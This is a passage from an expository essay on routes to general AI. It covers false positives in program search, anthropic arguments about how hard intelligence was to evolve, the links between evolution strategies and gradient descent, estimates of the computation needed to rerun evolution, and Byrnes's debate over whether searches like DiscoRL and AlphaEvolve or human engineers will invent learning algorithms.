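The missing explanation causes practical problems. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting, which already works well. Mathematicians value such problems largely for the methods people invent while solving them. According to Tao (2026), when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved related results about fluids with significant help from AI, they spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form, and Buckmaster explained the key ideas to him by telephone.

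### Sciences without a proof checker

Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a machine can safely try any number of bad ideas. The examples in an ARC puzzle are a weaker test. In Li and colleagues' experiment, about 9 per cent of the programs that reproduced all of a puzzle's examples still gave the wrong answer for the new grid. Sampling more programs produces more correct ones but also more of these false positives. In about half of the puzzles with false positives, a majority vote among the programs that reproduced all the examples would have given the right answer.

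In biology and medicine, where tests are slow and expensive, many more wrong theories may survive. A majority vote among the surviving theories helps only if most of them are right, and nobody can assume that when they all came from one network and may share its biases.

Sutton made a similar distinction in his interview with Patel. He said that proving a theorem means working out the consequences of assumptions, which is much like planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". In mathematics someone supplies the axioms, and the machine can't be wrong about them, but a physicist is trying to find the assumptions. The Riemann proof therefore shows that a machine and an expert can find an extraordinarily long chain of consequences, including new ideas along the way. It is much weaker evidence about whether a machine could come up with gravity by observing the night sky.

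Some of the methods carry over to empirical science better than Lean does. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it. This kind of criticism needs no formal language, so a model could apply it to the reasoning in a medical paper. It would find bad arguments, but not a false theory that is well argued. Only an observation can show that such a theory is false, and the 60 agents that vetted Claude's ideas about the zeta function couldn't make one.

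Hybrids may still be worth building for empirical work because they use less energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a system by Duggan, Lorang and colleagues that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its purely neural competitor. He concedes that its designers built it for one purpose, and says he would prefer a general system that could work out what each situation needs.

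Li and colleagues think program code is especially well suited to precise models of how the world works, in the natural sciences as well as in AI. They doubt that prompting alone would get language models to write good programs of this kind, because such programs are rare in the training text, but they estimate that around 100 hand-written examples could teach a network the style. They tested their method only on ARC, where the grids contain no measurement errors and every puzzle follows a rule that a person designed.

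## What would it take to reach general intelligence by something like natural selection?

People chose the main parts of all the machines compared so far. Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone choosing its parts, which suggests that a blind search on a computer could produce intelligence again. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before engineers managed it.

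Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two conclusions that people draw from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The first is that a problem blind evolution solved can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. The second is that engineers can rerun evolution itself once computers are fast enough. Only the second favours the evolutionary route. Both assume that human intelligence wasn't an extraordinary fluke.

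### Were we just lucky?

Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces intelligent creatures. The creatures on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, which arises because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. What should someone in room 7 believe about the coin?

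- On the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if someone had picked her at random from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
- The self-indication assumption adds that she should favour hypotheses on which more people exist, in proportion to their number. Tails means a hundred times as many people, which cancels the factor of a hundred and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

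The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that it evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Biological evidence favouring the second hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter. It is suspicious that a principle about counting observers could settle a question about biology so completely. The same principle implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many people like them must become certain of it.

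On the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so Shulman and Bostrom look for facts that observers didn't need in order to exist. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. We could have evolved without any of these animals, so they are evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't very hard.

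This evidence doesn't cover the origin of neurons, which came before those lines separated, or the step from a crow's abilities to a person's, which has happened only once. That might be because the first species to take the step prevents others from following. An octopus's brain might also be a dead end, just as a chess program is useful only for chess.

The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests how many hard steps led to human intelligence. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Humans evolved about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, with about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion years left. Of the planets that complete all n steps while habitable, a fraction of about 0.8ⁿ would do so that early. This is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, but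 only about one in 70,000 for fifty. So our history probably contained just a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has come in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

But the calculation limits only the number of lucky steps, so each could have been extremely unlikely. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit Earth's timing. The physicist Brandon Carter even argued that the timing makes intelligence look rare. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than it did here, we would expect to have appeared sooner, and there is no particular reason for the typical time to match the lifetime of a star. The remaining possibility is that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet has.

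Where the luck occurred matters for AI. If the improbable step was the origin of life or of complex cells, a programmer can ignore it, because computers don't need cells. A fluke in the design of brains would be a much bigger problem. The evidence from octopuses and crows is about brains, so the argument from evolution holds up reasonably well despite the selection effect, but this evidence does little to rule out a fluke in the last step to human intelligence.

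### Selection has the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule

Suppose a population contains three variants, and "fitness" means the fraction of each that survives to the next round.

| Variant | Share before | Fitness | Share × fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The products add up to 0.41, which is the average fitness, and dividing each product by 0.41 gives the new shares. In general:

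new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness.

Bayes' rule is the same formula as the one for selection, with probabilities in place of population shares and likelihoods in place of fitnesses. If a scientist gives three theories probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then sees something that had probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 under those theories, her new probabilities are 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39. Three variants with initial shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would have the same shares after one round of selection. After a second round with the same fitnesses, the shares are 0.09, 0.34 and 0.57, so the variant that started as the rarest makes up most of the population.

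The similarity extends only to selection. Neither formula can raise a share from zero, so new candidates have to come from mutation in a population, and from trained networks in Scientist AI and DreamCoder. Selection is also slow. The shift in the first round amounts to 0.23 bits of information, about a quarter of what someone learns by seeing how a fair coin landed.

### Averaging random changes

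Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms for adjusting numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. In the standard version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, start from, the computer makes N copies of a network and adds random noise to every weight. Copy n gets the weights θ + σεₙ, where θ stands for the original weights, εₙ is a list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the changes. The computer scores each copy, calls the score Rₙ, and updates the original:

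θ_new = θ + (α/Nσ) × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N).

Here α sets the step size. The new network is the old one plus an average of the random changes, weighted by how well each did.

For example, a network might have a single weight, θ, which starts at 1, and a score of −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. With σ = 0.1 and random numbers +1 and −1, the two copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and score −3.61 and −4.41. Multiplying each score by its random number and adding the results gives −3.61 + 4.41 = 0.8, and dividing by Nσ = 0.2 gives 4. This is exactly the slope of the score at θ = 1, found without differentiating the score. With α = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4.

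### Small mutations add up to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved something similar in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, for a scheme that looks more like natural selection. The scheme uses one network and no averaging. At each step the computer mutates all the weights slightly. If the error falls, the computer accepts the mutation. If the error rises by ΔE, the computer accepts it with probability e^(−βΔE), where a larger β means stricter selection. Otherwise it goes back to the previous weights.

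To see why this amounts to gradient descent, suppose a mutation moves one weight up or down by 0.01 with equal chances, and that moving up raises the error. The computer accepts every downward move and, say, 90 per cent of upward ones. The average move is

½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.9 × (+0.01) = −0.0005.

If the slope were twice as steep, the computer would accept only about 80 per cent of upward moves, and the average move would be −0.001. So the average move is downhill and proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent. For random mutations with standard deviation σ, the average move is −(βσ²/2) × ∂E/∂w, where β is the strictness of selection. The factor βσ²/2 replaces the step size η.

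Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 90 weights that had to learn a sine wave. Individual runs wandered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of a thousand runs followed it closely. For a deeper network with 7,489 weights, averaging a hundred runs gave nearly the same weights as gradient descent. If the computer accepts only mutations that don't raise the error, the average step still points downhill, but its size no longer depends on the steepness of the slope.

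The result holds exactly only as the mutations shrink towards zero. A network can still learn from larger mutations, though along a different path, but very large ones rarely help. The proof also doesn't cover populations whose members interact, or mutations that rewire the network. Both are common in nature, where sex mixes genes from two parents and a mutation can alter how a brain grows. The process that Whitelam and colleagues connected with gradient descent is therefore a very simple relative of natural selection. It is also less efficient than the average suggests. In the example, each accepted mutation moves the weight by 0.01, twenty times the average progress per step.

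### How much is training like natural selection?

| | Natural selection | Evolution strategy | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Many different organisms, which compete and often cooperate | Temporary copies of one network | Usually one network |
| Inheritance | Offspring get genes, but not what their parents learned | The next network is the old one plus a weighted average of changes | All the weights carry over |
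| Objective | None, beyond what happens to leave descendants | A score that people chose | An error that people chose |
| Information from one trial | Which organisms reproduce, and how much | One score per copy | A slope for every weight |

Training resembles evolution closely enough to justify saying that people grow language models, but not closely enough to predict that training will keep producing new kinds of thing, as life on Earth has. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes gradient descent as selection from a stock of random weight patterns that exists only at the start. Training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest, but it cannot add new variation to the finished network without disturbing what the network has learned. Natural selection gets new variation in every generation and keeps most of what already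 works.

Natural selection and training also differ in what they pass on. A human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to list the strengths of the connections in a brain, so natural selection had to find genes that build a brain that learns. Training sets a network's connection strengths directly, and the network keeps what it learns at each step unless later training overwrites it.

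The difference in information explains why developers prefer gradient descent. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how accurately an evolution strategy estimates the gradient when the score is locally linear. With d weights and N random changes, each tried in both directions, the average squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. One layer of a language model might have a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 17 million. With 30 random changes, the average squared error is about 560,000 times the squared length of the gradient. Making the two equal would take about 17 million random changes, whereas backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

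### Evolving models with billions of weights

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to improve language models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies at each step, though by that reckoning the method should be hopeless for large networks. The models had to solve arithmetic puzzles, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.) A model with three billion weights went from 10 per cent correct to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 32.5 per cent.

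Part of the reason 30 copies can be enough must be that the random errors tend to cancel over many steps while the useful part of each step accumulates. Another part is probably that the models were already well trained, so most random changes to their weights made little difference to the score. Starting a search from a trained language model is very different from starting one with a worm.

The same noise may also damage a model's other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that models tuned with evolution strategies lost earlier abilities. The updates changed many more of the weights than reinforcement learning did and were orders of magnitude larger overall. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the finding comes from one model, one training task with a small training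 set, and one other test, and that nobody has shown that large weight changes cause forgetting.

Researchers have also made the search much faster. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) generates the random changes to each table of weights by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 then needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 17 million. For models with a billion weights, this made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi later halved the number of trials per random change by comparing each copy with the average of the others. Given the same amount of time, a model with 14 billion weights scored 7.9 percentage points higher on school mathematics problems with their method than with Sarkar's.

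Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, using up to 1,048,576 copies at each step. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar size trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. However, the two networks had different designs, and the largest run took about 180 times as many computing hours as the transformer.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, as the number of weights grows, the update approaches the ordinary gradient, provided that σ shrinks fast enough. So at large scale this kind of evolution is mostly a way to do gradient descent with more computation. The extra computation is worthwhile where no gradient exists. Backpropagation can't calculate a slope through a step such as looking up a theory or running an ordinary program, but an evolution strategy only needs the final score. Sarkar and colleagues suggest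 using it to train networks joined to symbolic modules, which would include machines with a separate store of theories.

### The bill for a billion years

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution from the first nervous systems, a little under a billion years ago. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there are 10²⁴ insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all the other animals. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The total then depends on how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron.

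| How the computer imitates a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lumped together with others in an abstract model | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple model | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical model | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Most detailed model | 12 billion | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in one year. The top of that range matches the table, but the bottom looks a thousand times too low, because even the neurons in the table that take the least computation require 10³⁴ operations per second.

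In a 2020 draft report on when powerful AI might appear, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the computation needed at about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplied roughly 10²⁵ operations per second, for all the animals alive at one time, by roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Cotra's total is at least 10¹⁵ times as large. In 2012, ordinary computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, they would take about a century to become 10¹⁵ times faster.

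These totals are far too high as a measure of the search for human intelligence, because they include all the brain activity of every insect. Most selection was for other things, such as resisting parasites or growing up quickly. Natural selection also keeps producing mutations that have been lethal countless times before, and it cannot make use of the fact that two mutations have similar effects. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, set tests of steadily increasing difficulty, and stop testing a candidate as soon as its ability was clear instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knew. Evolving a general intelligence would take less computation than training today's models if the savings were 25 orders of magnitude, but would be infeasible if they were only 5.

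Starting later would greatly reduce the computation needed. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so about 10¹⁸ human neurons at most. Simulating that many for the six million years since the split from chimpanzees, at one operation per neuron per second, would take about 2 × 10³² operations. This is still millions of times more than training a Claude model takes. The figure is also too low, because a human neuron has thousands of connections and one operation per second is unlikely to capture what they do. The simulation would also need a working model of an ape to start from, which someone would have to build first.

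Other assumptions could increase the computation required. The totals leave out the animals' environment, which would also have to be simulated. Simulating it accurately down to the molecule would take an impossible amount of computation, though a simple environment designed to reward reasoning might work better anyway. And if human intelligence was a fluke, rerunning one planet's history would probably fail to produce it, so the total would have to cover a great many planets.

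Language models reached their present abilities with so little computation partly because they learn from text written by people, whose brains are the product of a billion years of evolution. Cotra's report also estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, which is within a factor of a hundred or so of the computation needed to train a current model. On these figures, nearly all the computation needed to evolve intelligence goes into finding a brain that can learn rather than into the learning itself.

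### Searching without a fixed target

A faster computer won't help a search that is heading for a dead end. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. When the search kept the robots that finished nearest to the exit, they collected in a cul-de-sac beside it, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When the search kept robots that ended up somewhere new, regardless of their distance from the exit, 39 of 40 did.

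In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal generally don't resemble the goal. On a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, Stanley got a car from a picture of an alien's face, whose eyes had turned into wheels. Nobody trying to breed a car would have picked the face. Similarly, natural selection didn't favour our Cambrian ancestors for any resemblance to intelligent humans. Stanley and Lehman conclude that a search for general intelligence should collect interesting things without insisting on progress towards intelligence.

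Novelty can't be the whole method. A maze has only so many places to end up, but a computer could produce new and worthless programs forever, so the method also needs a test of which programs are worth keeping. In natural selection, the test is whether something can survive and reproduce.

Jeff Clune made open-ended search part of a plan for AGI in *AI-GAs* (2019). He contrasted it with the usual approach, in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one at a time and hope to assemble them later. His alternative, an "AI-generating algorithm", would search for the whole system. It had three "pillars": finding the network's architecture, finding its learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which it learns. Clune expected the environments to be the least familiar part. The first two pillars would automate the work of AI researchers, while the third would replace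 the evolving world in which living things kept facing new problems.

The best-known attempt at the third is POET (2019), by Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley. It evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. It trains each walker with an evolution strategy and regularly tests walkers on one another's courses. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on one knee. POET moved its descendant to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the descendant returned to flat ground, it did better than the original. POET also produced walkers for courses so difficult that training directly on them failed.

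This is good evidence that a changing set of problems can beat a fixed one. But POET could only vary the roughness of the ground and the size of the gaps, stumps and steps, so its courses could never require language or arithmetic. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune proposed using a language model to select interesting new tasks. This makes the search much better at finding interesting tasks, but the judgment of what is interesting comes from people.

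### Who put the knowledge there?

Deutsch objects that artificial evolution may borrow its knowledge from the programmer. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he considers a robot that learns to walk by mutation and selection. Its programmer has chosen the legs and joints, written a set of sensible actions for the program to combine, and decided what counts as better walking. If the search stalls, the programmer changes the set-up and tries again. By the time the robot walks, the programmer may have supplied most of the knowledge, with the search only adjusting the details.

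He proposes a test using a robot that could walk if it had the right program. Its memory would start with random numbers instead of anything designed for the purpose, and only mutation and selection would change them. If the robot learned to walk, he would be wrong, but he guesses that it wouldn't.

Hillis's sorting program, which grew from random instructions, comes closer to passing than the walking robot, but Hillis still chose the instructions and the test. The language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch is awkward for Deutsch in one respect, because its knowledge of English plainly didn't come from the programmers. But it came from text other people had written, so evolution didn't create knowledge where there was none.

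An engineer who only wants a working machine needn't care who supplied the knowledge, and borrowing it is the best shortcut available. But the source matters to anyone who treats the success of evolutionary algorithms as a sign that a nearly blind search could reach general intelligence, because the searches that have succeeded so far were far from blind.

Deutsch also points out that nobody has reproduced the reach of the genetic code. The code took its present form when the most complicated organisms were roughly like bacteria, and it has since served to specify dinosaurs and people. He thinks nobody has explained why a system that evolved for such simple creatures can do this. Erden's account of development explains a small part of it. Genes control how cells behave rather than describing a body piece by piece, and much of the body then adjusts to the rest. When a limb grows, the bone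 and skin start first, and other tissues form around them in response to their signals. A mutation that produces an extra limb therefore doesn't need separate mutations to supply its muscles and nerves. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that evolution struggles with anything that needs several new parts at once.

Programmers who mutate a network's weights have no encoding as good as evolution's. That encoding was mostly in place before the first neuron, so estimates of the work needed to evolve intelligence that begin with nervous systems leave out the search for the encoding.

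## Will people or an automated search invent the learning algorithm?

By Cotra's figures, most of the computation needed to evolve intelligence goes into searching for a brain that can learn. People could skip that search by inventing the learning algorithm themselves, and Steven Byrnes expects them to. In his 2021 post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he separates an outer algorithm, which searches or trains, from the inner algorithm it produces. When developers train a network to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is usually gradient descent, and the inner one is the network, which converts the screen image into moves. For humans, the outer algorithm was natural selection, and the inner one is the algorithm the brain runs.

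Byrnes thinks the creation of AGI would resemble evolution only if three things were true together:

1. People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work. Choosing the number of layers in a network that people designed isn't enough. The developers should be staring at the result and wondering "What on earth is this thing doing?"
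3. The inner algorithm is an AGI by itself. A person who hears a hard question doesn't have to produce a few generations of descendants before answering it.

He can imagine AGI arriving with any two of these conditions met, but not all three. He prefers to compare the genome to program code. In that comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, which he calls "intelligent design, not evolution".

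He thinks the human neocortex runs a general learning algorithm while other parts of the brain calculate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating. Engineers would work out something like that algorithm and add their own rewards, since an AGI has no heart rate to regulate and no need to fear spiders. He thinks it much less likely that an automated search will find the algorithm and the rewards together, intertwined in a black box.

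Byrnes then divides the possibilities into five cases, according to how the system gets its knowledge of the world.

| How the system gets its knowledge | Nearest example | Does it resemble evolution? |
|---|---|---|
| The outer algorithm keeps adding it, even in the middle of a problem | A person learning throughout life | No, because the inner algorithm can't manage alone |
| The inner algorithm learns it from scratch, and the outer one restarts it after every edit | Evolution of the human brain | Yes, but each run would take too long |
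| The inner algorithm learns it, and developers carry it over to the next version | New software that keeps an old database | No, because people have to design the store |
| People write it in | Cyc | No, for the same reason |
| The outer algorithm builds it in, and the inner one expands it without help | A language model, in part | Yes, and Byrnes admits he can't rule it out |

He thinks AGI will probably learn as people do, with no difference between learning something new and working out the answer to a question. Under his scheme, a machine with a purpose-built store of theories would count as designed even if a search filled the store.

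### Why Byrnes expects people to invent it

Engineers who copied nature have not usually copied evolution, but that is a weak precedent for machine learning. The Wright brothers learned from soaring birds, tested model wings in a wind tunnel, and chose which wings to test themselves. They had to build every wing they tested, whereas a computer can test millions of small networks overnight. A commenter on the post also objected that machine learning is unusual because it already depends on enormous automated searches, and Byrnes partly conceded the point.

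Byrnes has a better argument, which is that learning algorithms suit human inventors more than an automated search because they are simple to state but slow to test. Gradient descent fits on one line, but training with it can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so a search would struggle to improve it. An image classifier suits a search better. It is very complicated, because it has to capture what trucks and dogs look like, but a computer can run it thousands of times a second, so a search can try a great many versions.

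The search takes longest if every version has to learn about the world from scratch. A child takes years to acquire common sense, and Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months. Suppose each run takes a month and the search compares 1,000 versions at once. Picking the best of 1,000 supplies at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information, so ten years of monthly rounds would supply at most about 1,200 bits, the amount needed to store 150 characters of plain text. Byrnes thinks programmers would never wait for this and would instead inspect each result, guess what was wrong and run smaller tests.

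These two arguments are in tension, because if a learning algorithm is simple, 1,200 bits might be enough to specify a good one, at least when people have already written the software around it. The calculation also assumes that each version has to run for a full lifetime before it gives the search any information. A search could instead use short lifetimes in simple worlds, though the winning algorithm might not work in a complicated one.

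In the case he can't rule out, the search has to produce a system that has a great deal of knowledge and can also learn. Byrnes thinks these requirements conflict. If training rewards correct answers to a biology quiz, a network can succeed with biology knowledge it already has, and training then doesn't favor the ability to learn from textbooks. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge. But predicting text seems to avoid it too. A language model can't have stored the names of minor characters in an unpublished novel, so it predicts better if it picks up a name on page 3 and retains it until page 50.

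Byrnes adds that developers would be solving the same problem twice, because both the outer and the inner algorithm would have to build up knowledge without limit. He expects developers to get the outer algorithm working first and then simply leave it running.

### The price of a black box

Byrnes's remaining argument is that an algorithm found by search would run more slowly than one written by people who understood it. Suppose a search produces a network that needs to sort lists, but the programmers don't know this. The network has to sort using matrix multiplications. A programmer who knew would have called an ordinary sorting routine, which uses the chip's built-in ability to compare two numbers. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, can't make this substitution, because it works only from the layout of the network and not from what the weights compute.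 Two networks with the same layout therefore make the chip do nearly the same operations, even if one plays Pong and the other plays Space Invaders.

He thinks this could make an evolved AGI many orders of magnitude slower than a designed one, especially if general intelligence needs several parts that calculate in different ways. A commenter guessed that the slowdown would be well under a factor of ten, because developers can choose a layout that suits their chips. Neither had measurements for anything like an AGI.

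Language models have since made the problem smaller, because a model that needs to sort a list can write and run a few lines of code. A search can also work on program code instead of weights, with the compiler translating the code as usual. Byrnes acknowledged in the comments that searching over a chip's low-level instructions would solve the problem, but he didn't think it was feasible. Four years later, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by variation and selection, was editing such instructions. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up one implementation of attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others, by up to 32.5 per cent. But it started from code that already worked, which is much easier than finding a mind among random instructions.

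### Had a search already done it?

One commenter thought the post was close to a straw man because it left out the bitter lesson, Clune's plan to search for whole systems, and searches that had already produced learning algorithms. Another replied that this was unfair, because people who rely on the comparison with evolution seldom explain it clearly enough to criticise.

Byrnes, by contrast, reads the bitter lesson as a warning against writing in facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, and not against inventing better ways to learn. People invented the transformer, for example, and few would call it a step in the wrong direction. This seems a fair reading of Sutton's examples, in which people wrote the winning search and learning methods.

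The commenter's best example was work by Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), whose search had come up with temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects an earlier prediction by means of a later one. Suppose a program expects to score 10 more points in a game. It makes a move, gains 1 point and now expects 13 more. The total of 14 suggests that the original prediction was 4 too low, so with a step size of 0.1 the program raises it to 10.4. In symbols, the new prediction is

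V + α(r + V′ − V),

where V is the old prediction, r the points gained, V′ the later prediction and α the step size.

Byrnes replied that the search had only chosen a formula of at most 104 bits, one of about 2 × 10³¹ possibilities. The researchers had made sure that temporal-difference learning was among them. Using the result would also require thousands of lines of human-written code, and people had no trouble understanding the formula.

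Even so, his claim that no search had discovered a learning algorithm was too strong. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, July 2020) had already described a search that found both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The search used only toy problems, but the resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient, could train agents to play Atari games with some success. Byrnes had allowed for exceptions but said it was telling that none had led to state-of-the-art results, a claim that was safer in 2021 than it is now.

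| | What the search changes | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | A network that tells agents how to learn | The form of the agents, gradient descent and the training games |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks of a program | The rest of the program, a first version of each block and the scoring test |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of an agent that writes software, including the code it uses to edit itself | The language model inside the agent, the test problems and the rule for choosing parents |
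| In-context learning | All the weights of a language model | The transformer, gradient descent, the text and the task of predicting it |

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, is the clearest case against Byrnes. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent with equations that researchers worked out by hand, but DiscoRL replaces these with a neural network. As *GREMLIN* (2026) describes it, this "teacher" network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions the agent should move towards. The agent then adjusts its weights by gradient descent.

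The teacher starts with random weights, so its advice is useless at first. Many agents learn from it, each in its own game. The computer estimates how a small change to each of the teacher's weights would have affected the agents' performance, then adjusts the weights to improve it. Repeating this gradually turns the random rule into a good one. The agents also make some predictions with no assigned meaning, and the search determines how the teacher uses them. After the search, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

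The researchers ran the search on 57 Atari games and then tested the resulting rule, unchanged, on two other collections of games. The rule beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. A second version, discovered on 103 games, also worked in games outside that set, including NetHack, a dungeon game that looks nothing like Atari. The rule could train agents with many more weights, on much more data, than any agent in the search. This strongly counters the argument that each trial would take too long, because the search can use small agents and the resulting rule can then train large ones.

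DiscoRL also avoids the limit of 10 bits a round, because it calculates a slope for every weight of one teacher instead of just picking the best of many teachers. This makes it much more efficient than natural selection and very different from it.

People still supplied the games, and much of what makes the rule good may come from them. *GREMLIN* tested this by replacing the games with sixteen environments made from random neural networks. The rule it found beat an untrained teacher on all 26 test games, so even random environments provide some information about how to learn. But DQN, an algorithm people designed in the 2010s, outscored the rule on most of the test games. The experiment was small, and a longer search might do better.

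Other searches keep the human-designed framework and look for improvements written in readable code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models propose new learning rules, while the agent's network, the optimizer (the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes) and the training loop stay the same. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from three well-known algorithms that people wrote. Its improved versions sometimes complete tasks that the originals fail, and several independent searches found similar mechanisms, such as making the learning targets depend on how far training has progressed. Byrnes could accept all of this because people can read the resulting code and see why it works. DiscoRL's teacher is harder for him to accommodate because its rule is a large set of weights.

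So he was wrong about how far a search could get, but not all three of his conditions have been met. DiscoRL finds a way of learning, but people had already decided that agents should learn from rewards by gradient descent. An agent trained with it is good at games but is nothing like an AGI.

### Evolution with informed mutations

AlphaEvolve applies variation and selection to ordinary programs. A user marks the parts of a program that the system may change, provides a simple first version of each, and writes a test that scores any finished program. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model, which suggests changes. It then runs the altered program, scores it and adds it to the collection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say in *AlphaEvolve* that people define "What?" and the system works out "How?"

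AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method at two levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 tables. AlphaEvolve's automated search found the 48-multiplication method by redesigning much of a small learning algorithm, a training procedure that searches for such methods. Over 15 mutations, it changed the procedure's optimizer, starting weights and error measure.

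AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that suggests its mutations. It made one frequently used calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. That speedup reduces the calculation's own time by about 19 per cent, so the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines too, which recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. These gains are valuable to Google, but neither discovery is close to being a new learning algorithm for Gemini.

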